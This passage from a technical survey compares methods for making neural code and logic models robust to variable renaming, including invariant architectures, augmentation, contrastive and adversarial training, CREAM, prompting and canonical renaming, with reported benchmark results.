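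An existing network can be converted, but it loses some accuracy. Işık and Li reused the embeddings of two letters in trained conventional networks as ★ and ○, then trained the networks for five more passes through the data. With up to five symbols, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.6% on propositional logic and from 98.0% to 95.1% on temporal logic. Much of the drop is probably due to the converted networks having no combined view. Networks trained from scratch without one scored about the same.

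### Random vectors and Renamer

An earlier method came close to invariance but didn't guarantee it. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol, 2024) gave each symbol an embedding in two parts. The first part is learned and shared by all symbols, and it marks them as symbols. The second is a random vector, different for each symbol, that only tells them apart. The method draws new vectors at every training step, so the network can't learn anything specific about any one of them.

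This added 13% to the training time. Accuracy was sensitive to the balance between the two parts. When Işık and colleagues stopped scaling them to equal length, accuracy on their larger temporal logic test fell from 90.8% to 29.5%.

This method encourages invariance but doesn't guarantee it, so different random vectors can also lead to different answers. On temporal logic, the consistency score was about 0.98 with five symbols or fewer, but only 0.28 with ten, twice as many as in training. Random renaming during training did slightly worse with ten symbols, at 0.26.

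Ankner, Renda and Carbin (2023), in *Renamer*, found that conventional Transformers don't become invariant to renaming even when they are trained on tasks where variable names never matter. Their own network is invariant by design, and it reduced error on a processor-simulation task by 25% to 53%. Renda (2024), in *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs*, explains that such networks learn to imitate a slow program, here a simulator, and then replace it. If renaming variables doesn't change the simulator's output, it shouldn't change the network's either. Işık and Li point out that Renamer wasn't designed to accept more symbols than it had seen in training.

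All of these tests use letters or other symbols with no descriptive content, so a model loses no useful information by being exactly invariant to renaming. Işık and colleagues warn that exact invariance could make a model worse on code whose variable names carry meaning, such as names for an electricity bill and a water bill.

### Adding renamed copies to the training data

The simplest way to train for robustness is to randomly rename the variables in the training examples and keep the answers the same. This needs no new architecture, and it worked well in the logic tests. But it is unclear whether the network learns to follow the structure or only to cope with the kind of change it has seen.

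Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested this on six models that predict whether a function has a security flaw. They used 11 code changes that don't affect the flaw. Two rename the function or its parameters, and others reorder parameters, insert comments or add code that never runs. For every pair of changes, they trained a model on code altered by one and tested it on code altered by the other.

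| Training code | Average loss, first dataset (accuracy) | Average loss, second dataset (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Altered in the same way as the test code | about 0.8 | about 1.5 |
| Altered in a different way | about 3.3 | about 7.6 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published percentages. Training on the same change restored about two thirds of the lost performance. Training on a *different* change made the loss larger than training with no alteration. The models had adapted to one kind of edit without learning to ignore irrelevant edits in general.

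The averages cover all 11 changes, so they don't show how well training on renamed code alone would have worked. Robustness does seem to carry over between similar changes. In earlier work that Risse and Böhme review, Yang and colleagues, who developed the ALERT search, and others found that models trained on one method of renaming also did better against another. But the transfer can be weak even between kinds of names. Shen and colleagues found that training on a half-and-half mixture of original and neutral names barely helped with misleading ones.

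Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled as vulnerable in the first dataset and could confirm a flaw in only 68. They argue that the wrong labels affect the absolute scores more than the comparisons.

Their other experiment shows a limit of invariance. They paired each vulnerable function with its repaired version, which often differs very little, and asked six models with standard training to tell them apart. All six failed, and their average accuracy was below chance. A detector must ignore changes that don't matter and react to those that do, but training on renamed copies addresses only the first requirement.

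### Contrastive training

Contrastive training acts on a network's internal representation of a program instead of on its answers. Each step takes a program x, a renamed copy x⁺ and some unrelated programs, and lowers the loss

L = −log [ exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(x, z)/τ) ].

Here s is the similarity between two representations, z runs over the renamed copy and the unrelated programs, and τ is a constant that controls how heavily the loss penalizes near misses. With one unrelated program and τ = 0.1, the loss is 0.02 if x has a similarity of 0.9 to its renamed copy and 0.5 to the other program. Swapping the two similarities raises the loss to 4.02.

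The training pulls renamed pairs together and pushes different programs apart. To succeed, the network has to use features that renaming doesn't change, but these don't have to capture what the program does. The number of lines or a call to `len` could be enough to identify the right copy. And if the pairs end up with identical representations, those representations no longer contain what the names described, so a summary based on them couldn't mention prices.

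### Training on the worst names

Random renaming rarely produces the names that do the most damage. Adversarial training searches for those names and trains on them, which amounts to choosing the weights θ that minimise

the average over programs x of max over r of L(θ, r(x), y),

where y is the correct answer and L is the loss. Ordinary renamed copies replace the maximum with an average over random names.

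Yefet and colleagues used adversarial training to defend code2vec against their own gradient search. The search had found a damaging name for 94% of methods, and after the training it succeeded on about 60%. Accuracy on ordinary code stayed nearly the same. This is a real improvement, but the defended network is hardly secure, since the search still fools it about as often as random names fooled the undefended one. The defence also makes training slower, because the search has to run again as the weights change.

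### Discounting what the names alone predict

Another approach is to estimate what the names alone would suggest, then give that estimate less weight. Gao, Gao and colleagues used this idea to build a system called CREAM in *Two sides of the same coin* (2023). Their earlier version of the work, *CARBON* (2022), gives the details.

In one example, the array in a sorting function has been renamed `f`. In the training data, `f` often stands for a file in functions called `open`, and the model labels the sorting function `open` too. CREAM tries to prevent this error.

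1. It splits the code into its names and everything else, and also keeps the whole. The same network reads all three inputs and gives each possible answer a score: T from the names, S from the rest and W from the whole.
2. In training, the network has to predict the answer from the names alone, from the rest alone, and from the average of the three scores. (For the first 10% of training, W takes the place of the average.)
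3. At test time, the final score is S + W + (1 − α)T, where α sets how strongly to discount the names.

With α = 0, the names count separately, at full weight. With α = 1, they no longer count separately but can still influence W, where the network reads them together with the code. The example below uses invented scores to show how this could work for the sorting function.

| Answer | S | W | T | Total, α = 0 | Total, α = 0.6 |
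|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sort` | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| `open` | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.8 |

CREAM doesn't detect which names are misleading. It reduces the influence of names in the same way for every program, including programs with good names.

Gao and colleagues added the method to several existing models and tested them on ordinary code and on code with its names replaced by random ones from the same dataset. Each cell gives the score without the method, then with it.

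| Task | Model | Original names | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a function (F1) | NCS | 28.5 → 28.6 | 12.3 → 16.9 |
| Name a function (F1) | CodeBERT | 40.8 → 40.5 | 17.9 → 26.1 |
| Detect a defect (accuracy) | CodeBERT | 63.5 → 64.1 | 57.2 → 62.0 |
| Identify the problem solved (accuracy) | TBCNN | 96.8 → 97.0 | 68.5 → 83.1 |
| Identify the problem solved (accuracy) | CodeBERT | 98.0 → 98.3 | 95.8 → 97.6 |

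Scores on renamed code rose in every row, while scores on ordinary code hardly changed. The paper's headline gain of 37.9% is relative; it corresponds to the 4.6-point gain in the first row. Some scores for naming functions fell, which the averages don't show. On JavaScript with the original names, for instance, CodeBERT's score fell from 29.6 to 27.1.

Most of the gain comes from parts of the method other than the subtraction. When Gao and colleagues turned off the subtraction by setting α to 0, so that names kept their full influence on the prediction, CodeBERT still rose from 23.4 to 31.3 on renamed PHP functions. The subtraction then raised it to 35.8, so about 63% of the improvement came from the rest of the method. On the other two tasks, that share was about 80% or more. Training the network to answer without names seems to be the main benefit, and including that answer in the final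 prediction probably helps too.

The models' robustness did not come from training the names-only branch. Without that training, scores on renamed code were slightly higher on two of the three tasks, though ordinary scores were slightly lower on all three.

Scores on renamed code kept rising as α increased from 0 to 1, but scores on ordinary code peaked at an α of around 0.6 and then fell. For each dataset, Gao and colleagues picked the value that gave the best robustness without much loss on ordinary code. Someone who doesn't know how often names will mislead the model has no similar guide for choosing α.

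### Warning the model, or renaming first

Users of a commercial model usually can't change its architecture or training, but they can change its prompt. Shen and colleagues tested two kinds of prompt for summarizing code. In one, they included examples of code with altered names and correct summaries. In the other, they warned the model that someone might have changed the names, told it to replace them with neutral ones before answering, and showed it how.

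The prompts had little effect on summaries of ordinary code and improved several scores on code with misleading names. For GPT-3.5-turbo, misleading names had lowered the ROUGE-L score from 18.8 to 12.8, and the best prompt raised it to roughly 14. With neutral names, the score was 15.0.

If the model had fully followed the instruction to rename the variables, it should have scored as well as it did with neutral names. Either it renamed them incompletely or the misleading names, which were still in the prompt, continued to influence it. A separate program could rename the variables before the model sees the code, which would guarantee the neutral-name score.

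Such a program can also make any model exactly invariant to renaming. It names the variables in order of appearance, `var0`, `var1` and so on, so that all alpha-equivalent programs become the same text, much as they do in de Bruijn's notation. If the answer contains names, the renaming program translates them back. A model that samples its answers can still vary from one run to the next. This takes far less work than building a new architecture, but it removes all the useful information in the names.

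Newer agents may gain more from cleaning up the code themselves, as they did in the security tests by Zhu and colleagues.

### Voting and running the code

Another option is to ask the same question under several random renamings and take the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gets it right under 70% of renamings. A majority of nine independent votes would be right about 90% of the time. But if the model is right under only 40% of renamings, the majority would be right 27% of the time. Voting makes the result depend less on any particular set of names, but it also reinforces the answer the model tends to give, even when that answer is wrong. Nine votes take nine times as much computation as one, and random renaming, like neutral names, discards the information in descriptive names.

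A user could keep the descriptions available by comparing just two answers, one with the original names and one with neutral names. If the answers agree, the names probably did no harm. If they differ, the names mattered, but the user can't tell whether they helped or misled the model.

When the question is about what a program does, running it is a more direct remedy, because the result doesn't depend on the names. But running it can't show that the numbers in `average_price` are prices, and it helps only after the agent has found the right code. This may be why agents that could run tests still did worse when Chen and colleagues renamed whole repositories.

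### Guarantees, costs and scale

| Method | Guarantees invariance? | Cost on well-named code | Use with general language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol-invariant network | Yes | Loses all descriptions | Needs conversion, and slows down with many names |
| Random-vector embeddings | No | Loses all descriptions | Needs training from scratch |
| Neutral names from a renaming program | Yes | Loses all descriptions it replaces | Works with any model |
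| Renamed copies in training | No | Small if original names stay in the mixture | Needs further training |
| Worst-case names in training | No | Small for code2vec | Needs further training and repeated searches |
| CREAM | No | Small on average | Needs further training, and reads each input in three forms |
| Warnings in the prompt | No | Small | Works with any model |

For logic puzzles or predicting a program's output, losing the descriptions in names doesn't matter, and a guarantee that the model ignores names is worth having. With a large language model, the easiest way to get that guarantee is a renaming program. In formal logic, the symbol-invariant network also learned more from the same data and handled more symbols than it had trained on.

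When names are part of the evidence for a task, methods that keep them still leave much of the performance loss from renaming. CREAM recovered about 36% of what CodeBERT lost in naming functions, and no method could recover some of the rest because renaming had removed the information needed. None of these methods evaluates each name separately, using `average_price` when the loop computes an average and discounting it when the loop does something else. To do that, a model would have to compare each name with the code, so it must first be able to work out what the code does.
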